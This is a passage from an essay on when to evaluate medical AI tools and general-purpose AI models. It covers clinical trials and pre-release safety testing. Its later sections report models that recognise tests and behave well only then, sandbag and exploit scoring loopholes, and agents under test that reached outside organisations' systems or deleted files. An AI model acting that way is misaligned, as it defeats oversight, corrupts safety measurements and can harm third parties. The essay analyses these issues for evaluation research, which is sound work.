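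The Wisconsin researchers looked for changes indirectly, by checking every two weeks for sudden shifts in how long clinicians spent on notes, how much they worked outside normal hours and how often they used the scribe. They found none. But these measures would miss a change that made notes less accurate without changing how long they took to write.

*A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) describes a similar case during preparations for the trial, when a change to a note template cut the accuracy of diagnostic codes from 79% to 35%. The team noticed because it was auditing the codes, and accuracy recovered after staff redesigned the template and trained the users.

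The MASAI mammography trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, and the software was updated while the researchers waited for interval cancers to appear. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 with version 2.1 on stored scans. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1% for the older one, so under MASAI's rules two radiologists would read the scans for more of those cancers. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

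Version 2.1 would therefore probably do at least as well as version 1.7 in a trial. This is inferred from old scans, though, and radiologists may behave differently when the software's scores change. A hospital that insisted on trial evidence for the exact version on sale would always be several years behind.

### Switching it on everywhere at once

An operation spreads only as fast as surgeons can learn it, whereas Vanderbilt's health system in Tennessee gave an AI scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day, 15 January 2025. Wright, Nall and colleagues (2026), in *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*, report that 1,223 of them had used it by the end of March, and that it had contributed to 20.1% of visit notes. Use grew gradually even though all the clinicians got access at once. Those who had not tried it would be a poor comparison group, because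 they had chosen not to.

Clinicians also became attached to the tool quickly. Of the 209 who answered a survey, 90.9% said they would be disappointed to lose it, though only 22.1% of those asked replied, and those who liked the tool may have been more likely to do so. Afshar and Baumann report that in Wisconsin, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35 as use of the AI tool expanded after the trial. The health system counted the savings in its budget. A later trial there would have to bring back the human scribes or compare the AI tool with having no scribe.

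The window for evaluation may become even shorter because Epic now offers its own AI note-taking inside its records system. According to PYMNTS's *Ambient AI Redefines Clinical Productivity at Scale*, hospitals therefore don't have to connect a separate product, a step that slowed adoption of earlier digital tools.

Yet central control also makes a trial easier. UCLA could randomly choose which physicians got access, and Wisconsin could decide when its physicians got it. Medicare had to stop paying for lung surgery to get a comparison group, but a hospital only has to delay giving licences to some physicians. This is easiest just before the tool goes live, when nobody relies on it yet.

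A hospital can also run a prediction model on real patients without showing anyone the results, which surgeons can't do with a new operation. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of Epic's revised sepsis model. Nine hospitals around Boston ran it from March to August 2024, before deciding whether to use it. Across 198,494 visits, its score was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was applied. At one setting it caught 82.4% of cases, and staff would have had to assess 8.7 patients for each real case.

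The silent test also suggested that the model's predictions partly reflect what doctors already suspect. Under the definition of sepsis used most in research, the model's score fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, which is often a sign that the doctor already suspects sepsis. Wong and colleagues saw a much smaller fall in their four health systems. A silent test can answer such questions without exposing patients to bad alerts, but it cannot show whether doctors would act on good ones. It is more useful for predictive models than for AI scribes, whose value depends on clinicians using the notes.

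### What happens to unaided skill

In a trial of an AI tool, the comparison group is clinicians working without it. If they have been using the tool in the rest of their work, they may have become worse at doing the task without it.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this at four Polish centres, in a study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. The centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors' skill is usually measured by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. That share fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI arrived (795 examinations) to 22.4% in the examinations doctors did without it in the three months afterwards (648 examinations).

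With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations in the later period. That was 2.9 percentage points higher than without AI in the same period, but 3.1 points lower than their own earlier rate. If their skill really had declined, a trial started after adoption would show a benefit from AI that only partly made up for a loss the AI had caused.

The study can't establish that. It compared two periods without randomising doctors to use AI or not, so the patients may have differed. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may look less carefully. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so the result is weak evidence about trainees, who might never acquire the skill. Three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built up over years. A better test would randomise doctors to have AI or not for several months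 and then measure how well they all perform without it.

Radiologists who use AI may become worse at reading scans without it. This possibility slightly complicates the MASAI trial, which randomised women, so the same radiologist could read scans from both groups. Nobody has shown that this weakened the double reading done without AI. But it would be a greater concern in a second trial begun after years of AI reading. As with older surgical operations, some hospitals may need to keep practising the unaided method so that researchers can measure what the tool adds.

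### DECIDE-AI and early live studies

Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published the DECIDE-AI guidance in 2022 for studies in which a few clinicians use an AI system on real patients, after it has been tested on stored data and before a large trial. It lists 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones that a report on such a study should include. The guidance was developed through rounds of voting by 151 experts from 18 countries. It resembles the early stages of IDEAL, whose lead author also helped to write DECIDE-AI.

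Researchers following it state which version they used, who the users were and how they were trained. They report errors and harms, how often clinicians accepted the system's advice, and how users' performance changed as they gained experience. If the software changed during the study, they say when and why, and what happened to the results afterwards.

This helps with the complaint that it is too early to evaluate, because researchers can publish something useful while the system is still changing. It would also have been a sensible way to catch Wisconsin's template problem. But DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline, so it places no duty on a hospital that doesn't do a study or on a vendor that updates its product without notice. It also doesn't require a comparison group or limit how far a tool may spread before a trial, so a hospital could follow it in one clinic and switch the tool on everywhere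 else the same week.

### Approving changes in advance

Under American law, makers of AI devices once had to freeze their software or risk needing a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each time they changed it significantly. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve planned changes along with the device, and two years later the agency published final guidance on how this should work for AI.

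The maker submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will retrain and test the software and what results the software must achieve, and assesses the benefits and risks of each change. If the FDA agrees to the plan, the maker can release updates that stay within it without applying again. An update that goes beyond the plan, such as one that gives the device a new purpose, still needs a new review.

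This eases the problem of software updates more directly than DECIDE-AI does. A hospital would know what kinds of change to expect, and trial organisers could decide in advance which updates to accept and which would require a new comparison. A company that improved its mammogram reader, as Transpara's maker did, would have to meet a standard it had set before seeing the results.

The plan's main weakness is that the tests usually measure accuracy on stored cases. They can show that a new version ranks cancers better, but not how radiologists will respond to it or whether fewer women will have interval cancers. The plan also makes updates quicker, so more of them may occur during a trial. It covers only products that the FDA reviews as medical devices, which generally excludes AI scribes because vendors sell them as administrative software. The sepsis alert reached hundreds of hospitals under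 the loose rules its critics described. The plan also doesn't stop a hospital from giving an approved product to everyone before a trial begins.

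## Whether testing general-purpose AI before release comes too early

Software that reads mammograms has one task, so researchers can agree beforehand on what counts as doing it well. A general-purpose AI model, such as one behind a chatbot or coding agent, has many uses that its developer never specified. Before the company releases it, staff and sometimes outside specialists test its abilities, behaviour and safeguards. Critics of this testing make the same complaint that surgeons made about early trials. They say it measures the wrong thing because the model does not yet have its real users, tasks and tools.

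### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures they adopt on thin evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk. The writing ended on 5 December 2024, but before the report was published in January 2025, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note. He wrote that on one test of abstract reasoning, the model had achieved something that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach.

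In the next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) keep the dilemma but change one side of it slightly, warning that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures.

Buxton's law is about when to do a study, but it bears on the evidence dilemma, which is about when to act. A government can escape the dilemma only if somebody produces good evidence early, and Buxton doubted that anybody would. Writers on AI evaluation do not seem to have used his law. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) uses the Collingridge dilemma instead. But the parallel with surgery is fairly close, at least for the "too early" half of the law.

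An early trial of an operation can understate what it will achieve because surgeons are still learning, and an early test of an AI model can understate what it will do for a similar reason. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power to work out each answer. People may therefore get more out of the same model six months after release than the testers did. If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, later improvements won't change the fact that it can do it, but if it fails, the testers may just not have found the right way to use it.

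In other respects a model is much easier to test than an operation. A surgeon's hundredth operation differs from the tenth, but a company can release the exact model it tested. It can also repeat a test thousands of times without a patient.

### Three positions on when to test

#### Test first, and release only if the results are good enough

Bengio's 2025 report mentions risk management schemes that require developers "to provide evidence of safety before releasing a new model". Under these schemes, release depends on test results, as it does for a new drug.

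The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, would set conditions even before a system is built. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has a decent chance of causing human extinction, "you should wait to build it" until you know how to avoid that. If a system is dangerous enough, finding that out after building it may be no help.

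In practice, companies have applied a weaker standard for release. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out, from their tests, that new models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers added safeguards in response and released the models.

#### Release gradually and learn from use

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI commits itself to "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes more of the reasoning in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. OpenAI once held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious use. At that time it expected AI to become powerful in one jump, which would have left only one chance to get things right. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is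 to "learn from the current system".

A second argument, which OpenAI makes in its statement of principles, is that society has to understand and adapt to each new level of capability, and that this takes time and can't happen "in a vacuum". OpenAI adds that it does not intend iterative deployment to be its only safety strategy.

OpenAI restated the position in July 2026 in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which describes a model trained to work by itself on long tasks. During limited use inside the company, staff saw failures that the existing pre-release tests had missed. They paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

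The episode is reasonable evidence for starting small. It is also evidence that the tests were inadequate, which OpenAI had to find out by using the model. We have only the company's account of how serious the failures were.

MIRI replies that OpenAI treats uncertainty as permission to carry on. Both agree that nobody knows how advanced AI will turn out, but they draw opposite conclusions. They disagree about whether lessons from one model carry over to the next, and whether people could recover from the first serious failure. Gradual release is a sensible way to learn if both are true, but if either is false, it could go well for years and then fail with no second chance.

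#### Evaluate from training onwards

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* takes a third position, though its wording is now three years old. It argues that people often evaluate too late to prevent harm, when they could have found early signs in the training data or in a small, unfinished version of the model. In safety engineering, the cost of fixing a hazard tends to rise steeply the later someone finds it. The paper accepts that early evaluation is less accurate, but argues that it "has the capacity to shape AI development more deeply". Later findings are still useful because a company can update software after release, though doing so has some cost.

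This is close to Buxton, Drummond and Sculpher's advice to evaluate early and often, with each test guiding the next stage of training. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws a similar lesson from transport, aerospace and drugs, where people had to refine their measures repeatedly and make sure the measures reflected real-world performance.

A developer who tests a model throughout training can also train it to pass the tests. A test that staff have used to improve a model is therefore no longer an independent check on it. The 2023 paper recommends keeping the tests used in development separate from those used to assure others, with different people running each set.

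#### Who has to prove what

These positions overlap. OpenAI tests models before release, and someone who wants to require models to pass tests before release can also want monitoring afterwards. Their supporters disagree mainly about what to do when the tests are inconclusive, which they often are.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thought the company's safety page subtly favoured releasing models unless there was indisputable evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A drug regulator has the opposite default and refuses a drug unless its maker proves it is safe. Weak tests rarely prove either danger or safety, so a company with the default Brundage described will nearly always release its model, where a regulator would nearly always refuse.

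### What the tests measure badly

Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and real-world behaviour the "evaluation gap". Poor tests cause part of it. Many benchmarks, the standard sets of questions used to compare models, are multiple choice, and a model can find the right answer by a shortcut. When most models score near the top, a benchmark no longer separates them. In red-teaming, people attack a model to find its weaknesses. The results depend on who the attackers are, what they are told to look for and how many attempts they get, so a model may still have weaknesses when they find none.

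A model can also behave badly despite good benchmark scores. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as before on benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms appear only once a model is in use. But the researchers found these errors by experiment, so a developer who thought to test for them could have found them before release. Bengio and colleagues have better support in another example, where models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a medical setting, across more than 300,000 real interactions.

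#### When the tasks are too short

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tries to avoid the weaknesses of exam-style questions by giving models practical tasks. It times skilled people on each task, then estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. For example, a model that completes nearly all the ten-minute tasks, half of the one-hour tasks and few of the day-long ones would have a time horizon of one hour.

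In May 2026, METR could say only that the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", because it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

Longer tasks would help, but preparing them takes a lot of skilled work. If METR wanted 50 new tasks of about 40 hours each and paid three skilled people to do every one, that would take 6,000 hours, or more than three years of one person's work, before any model had tried them. The testers could hire more people and finish sooner, but by then the next model might be too capable for the new tasks as well.

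The June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were even harder to use. They ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating, such as passing a task by exploiting a loophole in the scoring. The figure is higher if such runs count as successes than if they count as failures. Neither choice is obviously right, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the work, but it might have been able to do it honestly.

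The higher figure is at least 24 times the lower one. Suppose a company had promised extra safeguards for any model that could do a working week's task, about 40 hours. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed them would depend on how its tests were scored. For such a rule, the tests before release came too early in one sense, because nobody had yet settled how to interpret the results.

Even so, the tests were informative. A result of at least 16 hours shows that a model can often do work that takes a skilled person two days. A government can decide whether to prepare for such models without knowing whether the true figure is 20 hours or 60.

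### A laboratory trial of novices

Most tests of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon score the model's answers to questions. They can't show whether a beginner would do any better in the laboratory with the model's help. Hong and colleagues tested this directly in a randomised trial published in February 2026.

Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

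The trial was small for an outcome that rare. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, it would have required roughly 320 people in each group. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the separate tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, a borderline difference that could have been due to chance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably gave beginners modest help at best, and much less than the models' scores on written biology tests would suggest.

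So the evaluation gap can lead people to overestimate a danger as well as miss one. In 2025, companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. They based this on written tests and expert judgement. The trial ran that summer, and its results came out the following February. Judging by those results, the models of that period were probably less dangerous when used by novices than the companies had feared. The companies were still right to be cautious, because nobody knew this when they had to decide.

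The trial is much weaker evidence about later models. It tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones had replaced them by the time the results came out. Fineberg warned that a trial may describe a version nobody uses any longer. With most medical devices this took years to happen, but here it took months. A later model might, for example, be better at working out from a photograph why an experiment had failed, which could matter more to a beginner than knowing the textbook. The result is therefore a starting point for judging later models and can't be used as an upper limit on their effect.

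But researchers can reuse the design. If they kept the same protocol and tasks, and recruited a new internet-only group alongside each new generation of models, they would have something like a tracker trial. They would learn whether the advantage was growing, even if no single round was large enough to measure it precisely. Each round would still take months, so a company that wanted the result before every release would have to run the trial on an unfinished version of the model, as those who favour evaluation during training recommend.

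### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A surgeon who knows that someone is photographing the operation may take more care, and an AI model can also behave differently when it recognizes a test. It may recognize one because its training data includes text about AI testing, and because tests often look artificial, with an oddly convenient temptation or a scenario that no real customer would describe. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. In experiments, models have also scored below their ability on tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

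Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations of some kind, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.1%. If retraining lowers a model's measured rate from 1% to 0.1%, the model may now misbehave a tenth as often in real conversations, or it may have learned to recognise 90% of tests and behave well in them.

If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, running more tests of the same kind makes the result more precise but doesn't correct it. This most affects tests of how a model chooses to behave and tests in which a poor score would be reassuring. By contrast, a model that completes a difficult hacking exercise has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested.

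#### Simulating release

One remedy is to make the tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue that most pre-release tests cover too little, are unrepresentative and are easy for models to recognise as tests. They use conversations that people had with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. They keep the beginning of each conversation and have the new model write the next reply. Because the requests came from real users, the new model has fewer clues that it is being tested, and the mix of topics is close to the mix in the earlier model's actual use.

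The Decoder reports that in tests with OpenAI's GPT-5 models, the simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time and also found hidden misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but a correct trend can show that a fault will become more common without showing whether it will be common enough to delay a release. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI presents the method as an addition to its other checks.

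Past conversations also reflect what people asked the old model to do, and few people ask for something they know a model can't do. The simulation is therefore likely to be weakest on a model's new abilities, where the danger is least understood. Only the developer has the conversations, so an outside tester can't repeat the work without the company's cooperation. This is one form of the "information asymmetry" that Bengio and colleagues describe.

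### Harms that appear only at scale

Some failures are too rare to show up in testing. If testers run 10,000 conversations and see no serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, because zero failures in n attempts gives an upper limit of about 3/n with 95% confidence. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If each had one conversation a week, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean at least 210,000 failures a week.

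A company could rule out a rate of more than 700 failures a week by running three million test conversations without a failure. No surgical trial comes close to that size, but a computer can generate that many conversations. It is harder to make them realistic enough for the calculation to apply and to judge the replies, since an automatic judge also makes mistakes. Developers could therefore partly solve the problem of rare failures before release by spending more on testing.

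More testing won't reveal harms that depend on many people using a model at once. Bengio and colleagues give the example of many hospitals, banks and schools building the same model into their services, so that one fault makes them all fail together. They also discuss lost jobs for people starting their careers, weaker critical thinking among people who rely on AI, and loneliness among a small share of those who use AI companions. A tester can measure whether a model flatters a lonely user in one conversation, but not what a year of such conversations does to that person's friendships, or what happens to a profession when its employers all stop hiring beginners.

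Collingridge had this kind of effect in mind. Developers can at least think about it in advance. *Scenario drafting to anticipate future developments in technology assessment* proposes that medical assessors, who otherwise need enough patients before they can measure anything, write scenarios from the viewpoints of different people involved and feed them into an economic model. Bengio and colleagues also list scenario planning among the methods for identifying AI risks. A scenario is not evidence that a harm will happen, but a company can use it to decide what to start recording on the day of release, so that it has a baseline for later comparison.

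### Testing can expose outsiders

The risks of a drug's first trial fall mostly on the patients in it. Until recently most people assumed that the risks of AI testing were contained too, since a model in a laboratory could produce alarming text but could not do much harm to anyone. That assumption is no longer safe with AI agents, which act on computers instead of only answering questions. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had reached the systems of outside organisations that had not agreed to take part and did not know a test was going on.

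People outside a company can therefore now be exposed to its model before release. A company could withhold a model from every customer and still harm a stranger while testing the model's safety. By Chalmers's reasoning about new operations, a company that runs a powerful agent on a poorly isolated network is already experimenting on outsiders.

This weakens but doesn't overturn the case for testing as much as possible before release. The most informative tests of an agent are realistic, with working tools, long tasks and sometimes an internet connection, but these are also the tests that can go wrong. A cautious developer would require approval for the test itself, start with the model fully isolated, check how well the isolation holds, and add access in stages. This is a small version of the early stages of the IDEAL framework for surgery, applied before anyone outside the company has the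 product.

It also gives some support to those who want testing to start during training. By the time a model is finished, staff may have been using it for weeks. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they sell. A rule that applied only on release day would not cover this internal use.

### Which questions tests can answer before release

| Question | What tests before release can show | What they leave open |
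|---|---|---|
| Can the model do a dangerous task? | That it can, if it succeeds | Whether a failure is due to the model or to the testers |
| Do the safeguards work? | Whether known attacks get through | Attacks that nobody has tried |
| Does it help a novice cause harm? | A fair answer, if there are months to run a trial | Whether the answer holds for the next model |
| How often will it misbehave in ordinary use? | A rough estimate from simulated conversations | New kinds of use, and very long tasks |
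| What happens when millions rely on it? | Very little | Effects on jobs, skills and relationships, and shared failures |

For the first two questions, testing before release isn't too early. The answers are incomplete, but waiting doesn't improve them enough to justify releasing a system without them, and it is worse to discover a dangerous ability after release than before. For the last question, testing before release is too early, and better tests won't change that.

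Gradual release could add most in the middle of the table, but iterative deployment as OpenAI describes it has no comparison group. Like van de Poel's monitored experiments, it will reveal striking failures, such as an agent deleting files it was told to leave alone, but miss a small loss of skill or a slight increase in bad medical decisions. If the company chose its first users at random from everyone who asked for access, it could compare them with those still waiting. When access is limited anyway, this would not make any more people wait. The Wisconsin hospitals tested AI note-taking in much the same way.

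### What is lost by waiting

Suppose a model will be useful for a year before a better one replaces it, and that it brings £100 million of benefit a month if everyone has it. There is a 10% chance that it has a serious fault. The company can release it to everyone now, spend two more months on tests that would catch half of such faults, or give it to 5% of users for two months, which would reveal 80% of them. These figures are invented. The table compares the last two options with releasing to everyone now.

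| The fault, if there is one | Two more months of tests | Two months of limited release |
|---|---|---|
| Does £1 billion of damage, in proportion to the number of users | £150m worse | £114m worse |
| Does £10 billion of damage, in proportion to the number of users | £300m better | £570m better |
| Does £10 billion of damage however few people use the model | £300m better | £190m worse |

Delaying release for testing costs £200 million in lost benefit. The tests prevent an average of £50 million of damage with the smaller fault, which doesn't justify the delay, and £500 million with the larger one, which does. If the damage depends on the number of users, limited release does better than testing first, because it loses slightly less benefit and catches more faults. But it doesn't protect against a fault that one malicious user, or the model itself, could turn into a disaster during the first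 two months.

The third row is roughly the case that worries MIRI, and the second is roughly the one OpenAI describes. Both could be right about how well tests work and still disagree about releasing a model. For damage of the third kind, a company would need the tests first and should choose its early users by how far it trusts them, which conflicts with choosing them at random. It could start with a few vetted users, then choose users at random once the worst possibilities look unlikely.

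The example includes everyone's gains and losses, but a company deciding when to release mostly considers its own. It bears the whole commercial cost of a delay, including customers lost to a less cautious rival. Much of the damage from a fault would fall on other people, and Bengio and colleagues point out that the law is unclear on who must pay for it. If the company expected to bear only a tenth of the damage, it would treat even the £10 billion fault like the one in the first row and release at once.

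In Buxton's table of incentives for surgery, only those who paid the bills clearly gained from evaluation. The company that gains from releasing an AI model usually runs the tests, interprets the results and decides how much risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for anyone else to check that decision before release.

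## Whether wide use of general-purpose AI has made testing too late

Once a company has released a model, many people may come to depend on it before anyone outside the company has checked it. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September, less than four years after it launched ChatGPT. CTV News put the figure at 900 million in late February. Surgeons had only two or three years to start a good trial of keyhole gallbladder removal, so on Buxton's reasoning it should already be too late to properly compare life with and without AI.

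Whether it is too late to test depends on what has become entrenched. Companies replace a model version within months or a year or two. A product such as ChatGPT lasts longer, though its customers can move to a rival. People can keep the habit of working with AI when the model or product changes, and a trial needs participants who are willing to work without AI for a time.

### How far the habit has spread

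Businesses have kept using AI while changing suppliers. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes an index that Ramp, a corporate card company, builds from firms' spending. More than half of the businesses in it were paying for AI in September 2026. The share paying OpenAI levelled off after late 2025, while Anthropic's share grew sharply in early 2026 and became the largest. Overall use rose throughout.

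The US Census Bureau, which surveys employers of every kind, finds much less use. In mid-November 2025, 17.3% of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks. That share rose to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to a table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was about 40%.

These figures depend heavily on the wording of the question. Until November 2025 the survey asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and then about AI in any business function (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). The share of large firms answering yes rose from about 12% before the change to about 30% soon after it (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, 2026). In October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again because of an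 executive order, and it now asks about "Super Intelligence", formerly called AI. The first two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference. A Federal Reserve (2026) note cites a comparison of 16 surveys whose estimates for mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%.

In the Census figures with consistent wording, the share of American firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6%, which implies a logistic growth rate of about 0.5 a year. Keyhole gallbladder removal spread through Pennsylvania faster, at about 1.8 a year. At 0.5 a year, half of American firms would be using AI in roughly another two years.

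Many firms that use AI use it only lightly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. Tran (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, reports that in February about half of the businesses using AI did not appear to use it for any of the tasks the Census Bureau listed. A researcher could therefore still recruit several hundred small firms and randomly choose which get AI tools and training this year and which get them next year. Such a trial is already difficult among software developers, who took up AI earlier and use it for much more of their work.

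### A trial that went from too early to too late

In early 2025 METR, the non-profit that estimates time horizons, tested whether AI makes programmers faster (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years.

Each developer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the 246 jobs, a simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers had defined the jobs beforehand, they could not look more productive just by writing longer code or splitting one job into several.

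With AI allowed, the jobs took 19% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

A critic could dismiss this result with the surgeons' argument about learning curves, because only 44% of the developers had used the main AI tool, a code editor called Cursor, before the study. The developers also knew their projects so well that AI may have had little to add. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and the rest were unclear. They did not claim that the result would hold for other programmers or later tools.

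In August 2025 METR began a second trial, using later AI tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Together they submitted more than 800 jobs. Six months later, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that the new data were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part in a study that would make them do half of their work without AI.

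| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten who returned, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Only the first interval rules out the possibility that AI had no effect. Still, chance alone would produce a change as large as the one from 19% longer to 18% shorter only about one time in 40, if these are the usual 95% intervals and the two estimates are independent. The estimates are not quite independent, because ten developers were in both groups, and those ten may differ from the six who did not return. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

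#### How refusals distort the estimate

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had not submitted some jobs because they did not want to do them without AI. Withholding such jobs can lower the saving a trial measures. For example, if AI saves a developer 10% of the time on six jobs and 60% on four others of equal length, the average saving is 30%. If the developer withholds those four, a perfectly run trial of the remaining six will find a saving of 10%.

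METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the benefit, though it thinks most developers and most jobs were unaffected. The study also had smaller problems. One developer finished none of the jobs they were randomly assigned to do without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long any one job had taken.

The American women who could already choose between two prenatal tests turned down random assignment for a similar reason. But researchers can pay programmers to put up with a slower method, which would be much harder to justify with patients. METR paid $150 an hour in the first trial and $50 in the second. It thinks that the developers' growing expectations of AI explain most of the refusals, but the pay cut probably contributed. One of its proposals is a shorter, more intensive experiment, possibly at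 a higher rate. A comparison with these developers may still be possible, but expensive.

Such trials will become harder to run, though, as people get used to working with AI. One developer compared working without it to crossing the city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. After a few more years, a trial of experienced programmers would also partly measure how much unaided skill they had lost, and a trial of AI in colonoscopy might do the same for doctors.

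### Doing without a group that works unaided

METR has since tried comparing one AI model with another. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a note published on 30 November, METR randomly assigned people to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of their own working time to speed up the same model-training script. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the standard that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

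Participants in such a trial don't have to give up AI, and they can't hold back the jobs that suit it. The design resembles the tracker trial's comparison of successive versions. However, the trial covered a single task, and METR says that notes of this kind have had less review than its research papers. It also measures only what the newer model adds to the older one, not what either adds to a person working alone.

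In principle, a researcher could chain such comparisons back to a trial that had an unaided group, multiplying the gains from each generation of models. The chain would start with METR's first trial, but that trial used other people and entirely different jobs, so the result would be little better than a guess. If METR had run the fixed task with an unaided group in 2023, when recruiting one was easy, the later rounds would now be much more useful.

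Economists have used differences in when firms adopted AI as a substitute for random assignment. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, had data on 300 million work events, such as code updates and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They compared changes at firms that had just adopted the tools with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted them. Developers produced more code with AI, but the firms' output of finished software did not increase as much. With AI agents, code reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of updates for revision.

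A trial of single jobs could easily miss that bottleneck, because it appears only when a whole team produces more code than its reviewers can handle. The method's weakness is its assumption that early and late adopters would otherwise have changed in the same way. A firm that buys AI tools first may be growing faster anyway. Once every firm has adopted the tools, no late adopters are left to compare with, much as the comparison group ran out in Wisconsin's trial of AI note-taking.

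Researchers can also ask people how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked how much more value they were creating with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. The distinction is useful because a researcher may use AI to build a chart she would otherwise not have made. But the developers studied in 2025 were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, so surveys like this are weak evidence of the size of the benefit.

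### Withdrawing a model, or withholding it

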